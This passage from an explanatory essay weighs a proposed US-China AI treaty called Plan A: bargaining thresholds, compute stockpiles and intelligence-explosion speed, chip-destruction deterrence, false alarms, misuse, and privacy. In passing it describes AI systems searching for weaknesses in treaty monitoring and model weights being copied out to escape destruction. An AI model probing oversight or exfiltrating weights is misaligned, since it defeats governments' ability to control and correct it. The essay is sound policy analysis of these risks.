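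AI 2040 replies that racing is so dangerous that both countries would gain from stopping. The strength of this reply depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. Suppose the United States would have an 80% chance of winning a race and China a 20% chance, unless a catastrophe left both with nothing. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, so a deal that gives the United States a share s is worth 0.85s to it on average. If racing carries a risk r of catastrophe, the United States should accept only if 0.85s is at least 0.8(1 − r).

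| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Smallest share the United States accepts | Smallest share China accepts | Would both accept a 55 to 45 split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 21% | No, and no other split works |
| 20% | 75% | 19% | No, but the United States could accept 75% to 81% |
| 50% | 47% | 12% | Yes |

If Plan A ended with a 55 to 45 split in America's favour, the United States should accept only if it thought that racing carried at least a 42% risk. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not under current conditions, so for him the plan meets that condition. Many politicians would put the risk much lower, so Friedman is right that inspections alone can't produce a deal. But shared research might provide evidence of the danger, which would widen the range of deals both sides would accept.

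Friedman criticises the plan for assuming that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand the stakes. They might understand the argument perfectly and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party controls to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. Americans also disagree about the stakes. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees a chasm between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like himself, who don't.

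Economic growth might make the division easier to accept, because both countries could become vastly richer. Output in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". But governments also compare themselves with each other. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Plan A caps growth to prevent this, so the two governments would also have to negotiate the cap.

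Some critics think China won't want the deal because it won't think it is losing. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. China's leaders may doubt that an eight-month gap could decide anything. The plan's author conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but argued that it would strengthen America's, since the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. If both countries expect to win, though, neither has this reason to sign.

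Friedman would start smaller, with limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and a third party to settle disputes. He also notes that an American president can't order all this alone, because Congress controls spending, private companies own the data centres and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. Kokotajlo has since moved somewhat in this direction. 80,000 Hours reports that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. A smaller first step would require less of both sides but also do less to stop an intelligence explosion.

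### What the stored-up chips could do

Plan A lets computing power keep growing while holding back research on algorithms. Forethought compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. If the deal breaks down, AI systems will have far more chips to use in improving themselves.

The world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

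The last figure depends heavily on how quickly computing power grows after 2033. The plan's range for that growth implies that the year would shrink to between about five hours and a day and a half. The calculation also assumes that the fivefold rule holds over about four successive tenfold increases, which nobody has tested. Some step might take longer than a day no matter how many chips were available. But even a two-week explosion would leave governments very little time to respond.

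Algorithms as well as chips could fuel an intelligence explosion. Companies would have to publish dangerous methods, which the governments would then ban, so anyone who cheated could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

Kokotajlo accepts the basic point, which is why Plan A includes mutually assured compute destruction. If the chips built during the deal are destroyed when it ends, the race restarts at roughly its old speed. Forethought doubts that the chips would reliably be destroyed. Governments would have to detect cheating within days, while the cheater might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. They would also have to destroy the data centres before the cheater could defend them or copy the new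 model's weights elsewhere.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Even if the technology works, a government may decide not to use it. If the United States cheats and China responds by destroying America's new data centres, the United States will destroy China's in return. This would leave China worse off, because the United States has an advantage of about ten to one in the computing power in cold storage, compared with about two to one while the new data centres survive.

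Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning the race if both sides keep their new chips and a 10% chance if both lose them. Suppose also that destroying the chips slows the race, reducing the risk of catastrophe to 30%. If China counts defeat as no better than catastrophe, destruction is worth 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 of the prize, while letting the race continue is worth 0.2 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe. China should therefore carry out the threat only if it thinks the faster race has more than a 65% chance of ending in catastrophe. Counting the loss of the data centres raises that figure further.

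Those losses would be enormous. To stop a cheat from quickly rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of its physical economy. Companies would lobby hard against that, as Nvidia has against export controls on its chips. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but under this deal it could stop a government from punishing a cheat.

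Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would automatically destroy the data centres if they detected a violation. This would make the threat believable, as a readable program would, but it would also make mistakes much more dangerous. If each side's system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be about 18%.

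A third power would complicate matters. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to destroy them all, but China might be working with Europe.

The main alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way. Governments could allow more chips later, but they would struggle to get rid of valuable chips that already existed. The drawbacks are that improved algorithms leak more easily to covert projects than chips do, and that smaller models with cleverer algorithms may reason in ways that people can't follow. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar approach and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

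### Misusing the deal

A government might also destroy its rival's chips when nobody had cheated. The critic who pointed out the missing procedure gives the example of a China whose economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China might accuse the United States of a violation, knowing that the United States would suffer more from the destruction that followed. Suppose China would lose 25 units and the United States 40. China would be worse off if it cared only about its own losses, but better off if it was willing to lose more than about 0.63 units for each unit the United States lost.

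The plan relies on fear of retaliation to prevent this. That protection is strong against a government that mainly wants to be rich, but weaker against one that wants to dominate or has an unstable leader. The warning signs are also less clear than a missile launch on radar and as ambiguous as those for deterrence by sabotage, so an innocent government couldn't be sure that its rival would believe it was innocent.

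Friedman adds that such vulnerable data centres may tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. The risk seems less serious than he suggests, as long as the other side could still retaliate. China could still withhold its "continue" messages after losing its own data centres. The risk grows if one side finds a way to disable those controls, because it could then attack without losing its own chips.

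Governments could misuse the monitoring against people who have no say in the deal. They would have physical access to most of the computers that run AI, at a time when people might depend on AI for nearly everything. According to the same critique, computers that keep no record of users' conversations would be limited to the combined power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. The two caps on less private computing are a thousand and a million times higher. Cheating on training could lead to the destruction of chips, but the plan has no comparable penalty for spying on users.

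The plan's author replied that surveillance would be even worse under the other plans, except a shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. The author added that Plan A could allow far more private use and still work reasonably well. But governments might not allow it. They could keep all their promises to each other about training and quietly agree to drop the privacy rules.
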